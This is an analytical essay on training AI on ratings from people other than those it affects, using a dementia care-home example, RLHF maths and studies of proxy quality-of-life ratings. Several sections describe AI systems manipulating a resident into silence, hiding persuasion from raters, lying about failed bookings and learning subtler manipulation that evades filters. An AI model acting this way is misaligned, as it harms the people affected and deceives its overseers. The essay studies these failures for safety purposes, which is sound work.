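# Training AI on the satisfaction of people other than the person it affects

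## The rater, the user and the person affected

Developers of conversational AI train their systems partly on people's judgements of how well the systems did. The judge is often someone other than the person the system dealt with. A care worker may judge an assistant that talks with a resident, and a parent may judge a tutoring program that a child uses. Training on those judgements makes the system better at satisfying the judge, and its effect on the other person counts only to the extent that the judge notices and cares. The system may then get higher ratings by making that person quieter, more compliant or easier to please, including in ways the person would reject.

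A care home might put a talking assistant in each bedroom. One resident, Ruth, has dementia, and every afternoon she asks the assistant to ring her daughter. At the end of the shift, a care worker scores the assistant from one to five based on how Ruth's afternoon went, and Ruth gives no score herself. The assistant could earn a five by placing the call or by steering Ruth on to other subjects until she drops the request, and the two afternoons may look much the same to a care worker in the corridor.

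Ruth is fictional, but care services are already trying most of the other elements of her story. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots and an AI-powered voice. In *Caring over computing*, a study of digital technology and social contact in dementia care, a care professional describes a robot that starts conversations by proposing a game. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care* (Serban and Vaidyanathan, 2026) describes a British service that holds automated conversations with people with dementia who live in sensor-equipped homes. Deployment began in late August 2026, and the developers plan to add features in response to feedback from participants and other stakeholders. The service is meant to provide daily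 contact with participants and to reduce the workload of the teams who now telephone them. It could achieve the second aim without the first, because the workload also falls when a household gives up asking for help.

Staff already judge such devices by watching residents. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a study of video calls in care homes, one staff member cited a resident's smile and said he "did not become agitated afterwards". Researchers can also ask both parties. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers each completed a questionnaire after trying the robots. The caregivers based their answers on what they had observed and how they pictured the robots in their own setting. Ruth's case differs because the care worker's score is also used to train the assistant.

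### Who fills which role

The *affected person* is the one whose situation, behaviour, beliefs or wishes the AI's action changes. The *user* operates the system by typing or speaking to it. A *third-party rater* is someone other than the affected person who judges how well the AI did. A *third-party rating* is that judgement in any recorded form, such as a score, a comparison, a complaint count or a decision to renew a contract. The *buyer* pays for the system and usually also deploys it, which means setting it up and deciding what it is for. The *developer* trains the underlying model and is normally a separate company. One party can hold several of these roles, except that the affected person is never the third-party rater.

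| Situation | Affected person | User | Rater | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant talks with Ruth in her room | Ruth | Ruth | Care worker | Care home |
| A tool writes care notes from recorded conversations | Resident | Care worker | Care worker | Care home |
| A woman asks a chatbot how to get her father to accept a carer | Father | Daughter | Daughter | Daughter |
| A man asks a chatbot about his own sore knee | The man | The man | The man | The man |

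*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the note-writing tool, a prototype in Austrian nursing homes that drafts documentation from audio of care workers and residents talking. The 15-month project involved 24 care workers and 19 residents and recorded 40 real care interactions. Every summary contained something useful for the record, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material. A care worker has to correct any wrong inference she spots, and any she misses may change how the next shift treats the resident. Koeszegi also found that the system introduced tensions between care workers and residents, and that using it in daily practice raised concerns about privacy and autonomy.

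Researchers in human-computer interaction would call the resident an *indirect stakeholder*, meaning someone who is affected by a system but does not use it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that helps physicians take clinical notes, where the indirect stakeholders include the patient, relatives, insurers and hospital administrators. They suggest that designers ask who has little voice in design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed, and involve those people early, but they offer no formula for ranking indirect stakeholders.

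Ruth is the assistant's main user and talks to it all day, so she is not an indirect stakeholder, but she still has no say in its score. What matters for training is therefore whether a person's judgement enters the data, and using the system does not ensure that it does.

Research on assistants that involve more than one user has mostly studied people who deal with the assistant directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and extracted 118 instances of risk. Thirty-one arose in enterprises and other organisations, seven in healthcare and care, and two in education. They made 123 entries for the additional people involved, and 100 of these concerned people who dealt with the assistant directly, such as colleagues sharing it.

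### How human judgements train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is its best-known early description. The team started with a model that could already continue text and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good replies for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs of a preferred reply and a less preferred one.

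From such pairs the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the score an output would get from the people who judged. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

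The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the recorded pairs.

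Suppose care workers compare two replies to Ruth's request. Reply A offers to ring her daughter, and reply B suggests listening to some music. If the care workers choose B three times in four, the fitted scores put B ahead of A by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If Ruth had made the comparisons and chosen A three times in four, the procedure would have put A ahead by the same amount. Which reply scores higher depends on who compares them, but the equation has no term for the rater.

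The last step changes the assistant's *policy*, its rule for choosing what to do, which here gives a probability to each possible reply. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average r(reply) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones; it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of moving. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a large β holds the model near its starting point and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. The penalty guards against a familiar failure, in which a policy finds odd outputs that score well only because the reward model is imperfect. It offers Ruth less protection than one might hope. It measures distance from the starting model, which is a different thing from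 distance from what she wants, and changing the subject is a perfectly ordinary thing for a language model to do.

Training has grown more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, with a large share of reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where software can check the answer. Ruth's afternoon has no correct answer for software to check, so a system that learns from it has to learn from somebody's judgement. Chen and colleagues point out that preference training commonly combines all the feedback into a single score, without separately representing people who may have different aims and different standing.

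### How a third party's judgement gets in

Professional workforces generate the preference data used to train the most popular models, according to Lambert. These annotators are nearly always judging answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers were not the users, could misread what a user had intended, and could not see the setting in which a reply would be read. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so the ratings also reflected OpenAI's preferences. Even with this guidance, the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

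Ratings from ordinary users can also train a model on the satisfaction of someone other than the person affected. When the woman in the table asks how to get her father to accept a carer and taps the thumbs-up, she is reporting her own satisfaction with advice that affects him. The same tap under an answer about her own health would be first-person feedback, and the thumbs-up alone doesn't show which kind it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Lambert notes, however, that some applications use in-app preferences only to compare models.

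A deployer also keeps its own figures, such as a care home's count of complaints from families, how often residents go along with the bathing schedule, or how many minutes staff spend on each request. Deployers ordinarily use such figures to make product decisions, such as which version to keep or which feature to drop, and those decisions can be enough to shape how the AI behaves. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI launched it on the basis of those results. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

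A deployer's figures can technically be used for training as well as steering. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a general method for turning a yes-or-no signal from a live product into a reward model. The possible signals it lists include whether a user continues the conversation and whether the user comes back the next day. "No complaint this week" is also a yes-or-no signal. A developer could attach it to each of Ruth's conversations and train on the result, although a signal so remote from any particular reply would be hard to learn from.

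Contract renewals are too rare to serve as training examples. A home that renews once a year supplies one data point a year, and many things affect that decision. But a vendor who wants the renewal will ask what the manager liked and build more of it. Ouyang and colleagues saw the general problem in their own customers, who might not be pursuing their end users' well-being. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

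The last route replaces the human judge with an AI one. In constitutional AI, a language model scores replies against written principles, and developers can use those scores directly to train another model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that designers choose principles specific enough to encode some of their own preferences. If a care home supplied a principle such as "residents should be calm and cooperative", the AI judge could apply it to every conversation in the building, day and night, for very little money, but the standard would still come from the care home. An AI judge can also be used only to evaluate finished systems, in which case its scores influence decisions the way complaint counts do.

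### When the affected person does the rating

The Meta study used first-person feedback from users of the company's chatbot, who could hold a finger on a reply to leave a heart. About one message in a thousand got one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts, combined it at varying weights with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight and by 28% with a heavier one. They justify the method by arguing that expert annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users.

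Training on users' hearts has problems too. The heart-trained models grew bubblier, and giving hearts too much weight produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also tended to mark down refusals, including proper ones, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. And someone may heart a reply that they would think worse of a week later. But a user who dislikes what the chatbot is doing can at least withhold the heart, which affects the data directly. Ruth's objection reaches the data only if a care worker sees it, understands it and marks the assistant down for it.

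There can still be good reasons to use third-party ratings. Ruth may not be able to use a five-point scale, and an experienced care worker may recognise that she is in pain before she can put it into words. A seven-year-old's opinion of tooth-brushing should not determine how a health app treats it. Someone who wants help writing threats is not entitled to be the only judge of a system that refuses. A rating may deserve weight as evidence of how the affected person is doing or, separately, because the rater has some authority to decide.

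Two questions remain. When does training on a third party's rating reward changes in a person that the person would reject? And when someone else gives the rating, how could developers find out the person's *standpoint*, meaning what they themselves value, want and object to, and take it into account in training?

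## How a third-party rating rewards changing the person

A third-party rating can reward changes that a person would reject because it mixes the person's welfare with other things the rater cares about. When a care worker gives Ruth's assistant a four, the number may reflect how well she thinks Ruth is doing, how much trouble the afternoon caused her, and how she thinks a resident ought to behave. It will also contain some error. For an action a, one can write the rating as a sum:

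rating(a) = W(a) + C(a) + I(a) + e(a)

W is the rater's estimate of the person's welfare, C is the rater's own convenience, I is how closely the person matches the rater's ideals for them, and e is error. The sum is a simplification, since a care worker doesn't add up four numbers and the parts overlap. But the developer records only the total, so an action that raises any part of it counts as an improvement.

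### What raises each part

The assistant can raise W by improving Ruth's life in a way the care worker can see, or by just making her look better off, for instance by telling her a joke right before the care worker comes in or giving the care worker a cheerful account of the afternoon. C goes up when Ruth asks for less, whether she got what she wanted or gave up asking. I goes up when Ruth takes on habits and opinions that the care worker approves of, such as joining in with bingo or believing that people her age should stay in the warm. Changing Ruth is the most direct way to raise I. Random errors in e average out over many ratings, but consistent ones don't. If the care worker always marks generously after a quiet shift, a reward model can learn that pattern and the policy can exploit it.

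Better measurement would help with W and e but not with I. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, points out that a system can measure a behaviour accurately and still do harm if the standard behind the measurement is bad. The review covers systems that grade pupils, measure their engagement or assess child-protection risk. Children often meet these systems only through adults and institutions, and may have no meaningful way to challenge a decision.

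Rewarding an AI even slightly for calm or convenience may do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an AI that can either move on to a final goal or stay at a halfway point useful only for reaching it. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, followed by a very long stretch without one. In the paper's main example, even a small reward for the halfway point makes staying there the policy with the highest average reward. Calm can be a halfway point of this kind in care. A care worker calms Ruth so that the two of them can sort out what Ruth wants, but an assistant rewarded for calm could keep earning credit for it all afternoon and would earn credit for a walk only once.

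### Ruth asks to go outdoors

Suppose Ruth keeps asking to go outdoors, and a walk with company would be safe for her. The assistant can arrange a walk, distract her, or persuade her over several weeks that going out is unsafe. The numbers below are invented. Scores can be negative, and adding the same amount to all the care worker's scores would not change the result.

| Course of action | Probability before training | Care worker's score | Ruth's present score | Probability after training |
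|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a walk | 0.60 | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Distract her | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Persuade her | 0.10 | 4 | −3 | 0.59 |

The care worker could arrive at these scores without ill will. She might give the walk 3 for Ruth's welfare and take off 2 because somebody has to leave the floor to go with her. Distraction might get 1 for welfare and 1 for convenience. Persuasion might get 1 for welfare because Ruth seems settled, 2 for convenience because the requests stop for good, and 1 more because the care worker thinks frail residents should be cautious. She would then give the walk the lowest score even though she believes it is best for Ruth.

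The probabilities in the last column come from the training objective described earlier, which is the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. At the optimum, score − β × log(new probability / starting probability) has to be the same for every action. Otherwise the developer could improve the total by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Rearranging gives

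new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

With β = 1, the walk gets 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, distraction gets 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and persuasion gets 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46. Dividing each by their total, 9.31, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. The care worker's mean score rises from 1.6 to 3.0. Ruth's mean, by her present scores, falls from 2.4 to −0.8.

Ruth ranks the options in exactly the opposite order to the care worker, so any amount of this training lowers her average. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only limits how far it falls. With β = 2, the assistant chooses persuasion 29% of the time and Ruth's average is about 1.0. With β = 0.5, it chooses persuasion 93% of the time and her average is about −2.7.

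The starting probability matters too. An assistant that began with a 10% chance of talking Ruth out of her wish would already be a poor product. If the chance began at 0.1%, with the walk still twice as likely as distraction, training at β = 1 would raise it to about 1.3%. That is still rare, but an assistant serving thousands of residents would talk some of them out of their wishes.

### If Ruth gave the scores

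The same calculation would favour the walk if Ruth rated the assistant herself. With her present scores, the probability of a walk rises to about 0.98 and persuasion almost disappears. It makes little difference if she gives her scores afterwards. Once persuaded, Ruth would score the persuasion +1 instead of −3, but her score for the walk would still be 4, and the assistant would arrange the walk about 97% of the time. (Whether her later approval should count for anything is a separate question.)

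First-person feedback can still reward a system for changing someone. A person's *evaluation function* gives the score that the person, in a particular state of mind, assigns to each outcome. A training objective has an *influence incentive* if it tends to reward changing that function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he scores the outcome at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores the same material at +100. If the objective is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, over more than two steps, the system's best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

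Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of behaviour in a real language model with simulated users. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error. The model learned to lie about the booking or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to treat everyone else normally.

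In these cases the AI influences the same person who scores it, which limits the influence somewhat. The system loses 100 points at the start because Bob objects, and it recovers them only if he ends up giving high scores. When a care worker gives the scores, Ruth's objection doesn't automatically lower them. Her −3 is in the table, but it wasn't used to calculate the new probabilities.

Ruth doesn't have to end up pleased, either. She might stop asking because she is convinced, because she is frightened or because she has given up, and a care worker who cannot tell these apart will give them all the same score. The assistant also still has an incentive to influence the care worker, for example with flattering summaries of the day. Third-party feedback therefore rewards changing someone who gives no score, in addition to changing the rater, which first-person feedback also rewards.

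### When the complaints stop

When a resident is quiet, that is usually some evidence that she is content. Suppose Ruth asks to go out on 80% of the days when she is unhappy indoors and on 10% of the days when she is content. A day without a request is then 4.5 times as likely if she is content (90% against 20%). A care worker who first thought both equally likely should, after one such day, put the probability that Ruth is content at about 82%.

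After weeks of persuasion, Ruth might ask on only 5% of days, both when she is content and when she isn't. A quiet day is then equally likely in either case, so it should leave the care worker as undecided as before. But if the care worker doesn't know about the persuasion, she will still treat each quiet day as 82% likely to be a good one, and there are now many more quiet days. The persuasion has raised W, the estimate of Ruth's welfare, by changing how often she asks so that it no longer depends on whether she is content.

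The damage also carries over into later training. Next month's data will contain hardly any requests to go outdoors, so a reward model fitted to it will learn little about how to answer them. A manager checking the complaints log will also find fewer signs of trouble. If Ruth were unhappy but still asking, there would at least be a record that somebody could act on.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, found something similar among 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI health and companionship tools. The researchers interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors and relatives for the other 14. People with mild impairment often objected to the tools' restrictions, such as having to get a relative's approval. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," one of them said. Such objections were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe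 impairment. One caregiver reported that a woman "just does whatever she's told" and showed no sign of finding it troublesome. The researchers warn that the more a design suppresses people's participation, the better it may look in assessments that rely on caregivers.

Nobody trained an AI on ratings in that study. The silence may have had several causes, including the illness itself, lower expectations and caregivers doing more of the work, and it may sometimes have reflected real contentment. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. Whatever the cause, the caregivers were judging from the same silence.

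### Whether the care worker notices

So far the care worker has scored the persuasion without knowing about it. Suppose she notices it with probability q and, when she does, scores it −5. The expected score for persuasion becomes

4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q

The average score for persuasion stays above the score for distraction, 2, until q reaches 2/9, or about 22%, and above the score for the walk, 1, until q reaches 1/3. The effect on the trained assistant also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reward model predicts the average score, β = 1, and the care worker catches one case in ten, the trained assistant chooses persuasion about 37% of the time. With the same reward model and β, training makes persuasion more common as long as q is below about 28%.

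The score drops only if the care worker both notices the persuasion and objects to it. If she finds out and thinks Ruth is better off indoors, the score stays at 4. With m as the probability that she objects once she has noticed, the expected score is 4 − 9qm. If she notices half of the cases and objects to 40% of those, persuasion still has the highest expected score of the three, at 2.2. Harsher scores would make up for some of the missed cases. At −20 instead of −5, persuasion would no longer have the highest expected score once q exceeded 1/12, but a one-to-five scale doesn't allow a score that low.

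The assistant's behaviour can also change q. Each fall of ten percentage points adds another 0.9 to the expected score, so training favours less visible ways of persuading Ruth. A passing remark about slippery paths every few days is harder to spot than an argument. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a comparable case in which an AI runs commands on a computer and the human judge sees only a log. If the AI can hide its errors from the log, training can favour hiding them, and the judge then overestimates its performance. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the AI fills the log with detail the judge would rather not see, because the judge would otherwise underrate it. A care assistant might similarly wake Ruth from a nap at the end of a shift to show that it is keeping her company.

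Adding a second judge may not prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

### Hibbard's warning

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would receive reinforcement when people were happy. He later described the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that such an AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) repeats the point about expressions of happiness, using the example of an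 AI that first earns reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that the reward keeps coming. Hibbard credits earlier versions of the worry to the AI researchers Daniel Dewey and Marcus Hutter. Hutter wrote in 2005 about AIs manipulating or threatening the people who reward them.

Hibbard had in mind machines far more powerful than a bedroom assistant, but a care worker who scores Ruth's afternoon by her smile has the same role as his machine's recognition system. An assistant can, without surgery, change how often Ruth smiles or asks for things.

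In the book, Hibbard proposes judging each possible future by the values people have now, before the AI can alter them. Persuading Ruth would then score −3 no matter how she felt about it later. He also wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically, because he thought it would be catastrophic for machines to keep serving values that people had outgrown.

The proposal works less well when someone else supplies the values. For young children, Hibbard suggests taking them from a model of the parents or guardians. Using the parents' current values removes the AI's reason to alter the parents. But the child is part of the world the parents are judging, so the AI could raise its score by changing the child into someone the parents would prefer.

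### Is the AI merely indifferent?

An AI trained on someone else's satisfaction might do no worse than ignore the affected person. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, November 2026) contains a theorem that describes what that indifference would amount to. The paper takes up AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, and considers a learner whose only objective is its own reward. The theorem compares two worlds that are identical except for which outcomes count as harm to the recipient. If neither the learner's reward nor its inputs depend on that difference, training follows exactly the same path in both worlds and produces the same behaviour.

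The one-line proof is sound because the labels don't appear in the calculation, so changing them cannot change the result. Balogh also ran the comparison in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. Inverting every harm label left the learner's training path bit-for-bit identical. In a later test, a learner of this kind missed about 0.35 requests per time step, averaged with more weight on early steps. It almost never gave anyone water, which is the only reason it almost never gave anyone poisoned water.

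The theorem doesn't normally apply to a care worker's score, because that score depends to some degree on how Ruth is doing. Balogh calls a source whose signal depends on what happens to the recipient a witness. The theorem does bear on cruder signals such as complaint counts. Residents in two care homes might stop asking to go out, in one because they are content and in the other because they have lost hope. If the conversations and the complaint counts match exactly, training on complaints produces the same assistant in both homes. Although that assistant is indifferent to why the residents are quiet, training has still rewarded it for making them quiet.

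Indifference can also turn into harm when resources are limited. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI whose objective includes only some of the things a person values, all of which draw on a shared budget. They prove that if the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, everything left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could give up a little of something omitted to gain more of something in its objective. Walks use staff time, so an assistant that scores well for quiet residents and saved minutes, but gets nothing for outings, would have reason to cut outings as far as it could.

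A witness's ratings may also be mixed with those of a less careful source. Balogh's simulation uses a separate learned measure to grade each action from 0 to 1, and blocks actions graded below 0.5 when a better one is available. Poisoning someone has a true grade of 0, and missing a request has a true grade of 0.2. Balogh then adds a source that grades everything 1. Once that source supplies three eighths of the training signal, the learned grade for missing a request reaches 0.5 and the action is no longer blocked. Poisoning is no longer blocked once the source supplies half. The exact fractions depend on the grades Balogh chose, but the milder harm gets through first, and most people would consider ignoring a request for a walk a mild harm.

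### When the incentive disappears

Ruth's example assumes that the care worker's scores stay fixed, that training reaches the best policy for those scores, and that the assistant can change what Ruth believes. It also treats weeks of persuasion as a single choice with a single score. In practice, developers rate single replies or conversations, and it is hard to tell from a score given in March which remark in February earned it. For persuasion to emerge, each small step would probably have to raise the score by itself, for instance because a remark about the cold shortens that day's argument. This seems plausible, because Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge within a few rounds of training on exchanges only one or two turns long.

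*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for whether an incentive like this can exist. For a single decision, an objective can reward an AI for controlling something only if a chain of cause and effect runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the reward. In Ruth's case, the chain runs from what the assistant tells her, to what she wants, to how often she asks, to the care worker's score. Breaking at least one link in every such chain removes the incentive. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and an AI with no incentive to change Ruth might still change her as a side effect.

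One way to break the chain is to make the score independent of any change in Ruth. Everitt and colleagues suggest this for a system that recommends posts. Its designers could reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that shifting the user's opinions would not raise its reward. A well-informed care worker who cared only about Ruth's own standpoint could do the same by scoring the options 4, 1 and −3, as Ruth does now. The assistant would then arrange the walk about 98% of the time. The care worker would have to know about the persuasion and score by what Ruth wanted before it. If she asked Ruth afterwards instead, the score would again depend on the change in Ruth. The walk would still score highest with these numbers, but only because Ruth would rate the persuasion option +1 afterwards. If more thorough persuasion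 raised that rating to +6, it would score higher than the walk.

The incentive also disappears if the AI cannot change the person. That condition is hard to meet for conversational systems, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that interacting with an AI can change what people want, whether or not anyone intends it. It proposes one cap on how far a person's preferences may shift at each step and another on the total shift over a period. Ruth would need the second cap, since several weeks of gentle remarks could stay under the first.

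Even an assistant that could not change Ruth might serve her badly. Without persuasion, but with everything else in the example the same, the assistant starts out arranging a walk two-thirds of the time and distracting her the other third. After training on the care worker's scores with β = 1, it distracts her 58% of the time, even though she still wants to go out and still asks.

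## What caregivers' and observers' ratings measure

The scores in Ruth's example are invented, but researchers have collected thousands of real judgements like the care worker's, many of them in dementia care. They ask people about their own lives and ask someone who looks after them the same questions. A person's own answer is a *self-report*, and an answer someone else gives on their behalf is a *proxy rating*. The two usually don't match, so a developer can't assume that a care worker's estimate of Ruth's welfare is a good substitute for her own.

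### Carers and people with dementia

Dixit, Spreadbury and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, studied 26 people whose dementia had begun before they were 65, each with a carer, usually a spouse or partner. Patient and carer each rated the patient's quality of life on the QoL-AD (Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease), a questionnaire with 13 items such as mood, memory, friends, money and life as a whole. Each item scores from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals run from 13 to 52. The patients' ratings averaged 35.7 and the carers' averaged 29.0, a difference of about half a point per item on average.

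Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, found a smaller gap in a much larger sample. They used data from RightTimePlaceCare, a study of dementia care in eight European countries, and analysed the 1,330 cases with total scores from both the person with dementia and a proxy. An informal carer, usually a relative, answered for each of the 854 people living at home, and the best-informed member of staff answered for each of the 476 in nursing institutions. The proxies gave their own opinion of the person's life rather than guessing what the person would say. The self-reports averaged 33.2 and the proxy ratings 29.8.

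Individual pairs differed far more than the averages did. Römhild and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to three points either way. The limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences between paired ratings, ran from 15.7 points below the self-report to 8.5 points above it.

Staff ratings averaged one point below residents' own scores, compared with 4.7 points below for informal carers at home. But the limits of agreement for staff ran from 13.4 points below to 11.4 above, a slightly wider range than for informal carers. Staff overrated some residents and underrated others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. No relatives rated the people in institutions, so the data cannot show whether staff are better judges or people in institutions are easier to judge.

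The same thing happened on single questions. Römhild and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The highest kappa was 0.26, for marriage. For "life as a whole" it was 0.02, although the two average ratings were close, at 2.6 and 2.4.

In *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 382 people with dementia, 248 family caregivers and 124 home-care nurses in Japan. The nurses' ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in the self-reports (a correlation of 0.351), and the families' ratings for about 6% (0.236). Some of the mismatch may come from the questions, because the people with dementia answered four simple questions while the nurses and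 families filled in a different six-item scale.

Carers sometimes rate a person's health as better than the person does. Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, compared how 174 people and their carers rated the person's health in five areas, such as mobility and pain, with five possible answers for each. Carers rated people who reported no problems as worse off than they said, and people who reported problems as better off. This is partly because "no problems" is the best possible answer, so a carer who disagrees with it can only choose a worse one. But carers also chose the middle answers twice as often as the people they cared for, perhaps because they were unsure.

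### What carers bring to the rating

A carer's rating may also depend on how the carer is doing. Römhild and colleagues found that carers at home who were under a heavier general burden gave lower ratings relative to the person's own. The gap between self-report and proxy rating was 0.10 points wider for each extra point on a burden questionnaire that runs from 0 to 88, but 0.14 points narrower for each extra point of distress at the person's symptoms.

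Taken separately, carers' burden and their distress about symptoms each went with a wider gap between their ratings and the self-reports. But carers with a heavy burden tend to be distressed by symptoms too, and when two measures overlap that much, a regression has trouble dividing the effect between them and can give one of them a misleading sign. Römhild and colleagues don't conclude that distress made carers more generous, and it would be odd if it did. The effects were modest. A carer one standard deviation above the average burden, or about 16 points, would rate the person about 1.6 points lower relative to the self-report. All the variables in the home-care analysis together explained only 8% of the variation in the gap.

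Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, asked whether carers project their own quality of life onto the person they look after. They interviewed 175 people with dementia and their carers separately, and repeated the interviews with as many as they could after six and twelve months. Carers rated their own health and the patient's on a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 100 (the best). The two ratings correlated at 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20 in the three rounds. For a score built from specific questions, on topics such as walking, washing and pain, the correlations fell to between 0.11 and 0.13 and were no longer statistically significant. Carers may project more when the question is vague.

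Explanations other than projection are possible. Most of the carers were the patients' spouses or children, who may share the patient's home and troubles, and the analysis did not adjust for what the patients said about themselves. Some people also give higher numbers than others, whatever they are rating. Carers who were happier with their own finances rated the patient's health lower, which simple projection would not explain.

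Evidence from care homes suggests that staff ratings reflect both the residents' lives and the staff's own state. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, reviewed 17 papers and found that staff who were distressed, burnt out or under stress rated residents' quality of life lower. In one of the studies, relatives' ratings were also lower where staff were more distressed, but the link was less than half as strong. So residents may be worse off where staff are struggling, but that probably doesn't fully explain the lower staff ratings.

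Staff and relatives also seem to respond to different things. In one study in the review, residents' challenging behaviour was associated with lower ratings from staff but not from relatives, who may not be there when it happens. In another, observed restraint of residents was associated with clearly lower ratings from relatives, but the association with staff ratings was much weaker and could have been due to chance. If those patterns hold more widely, an assistant trained on staff ratings would be rewarded more for reducing residents' challenging behaviour than for reducing the use of restraint.

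### Strangers reading text

People who label text for AI training usually know even less about the person than a carer does. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such labellers read a stranger's feelings. In the study, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the six people shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

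| Labellers | Share of the authors' emotions they found (recall) | Share of their labels that authors shared (precision) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

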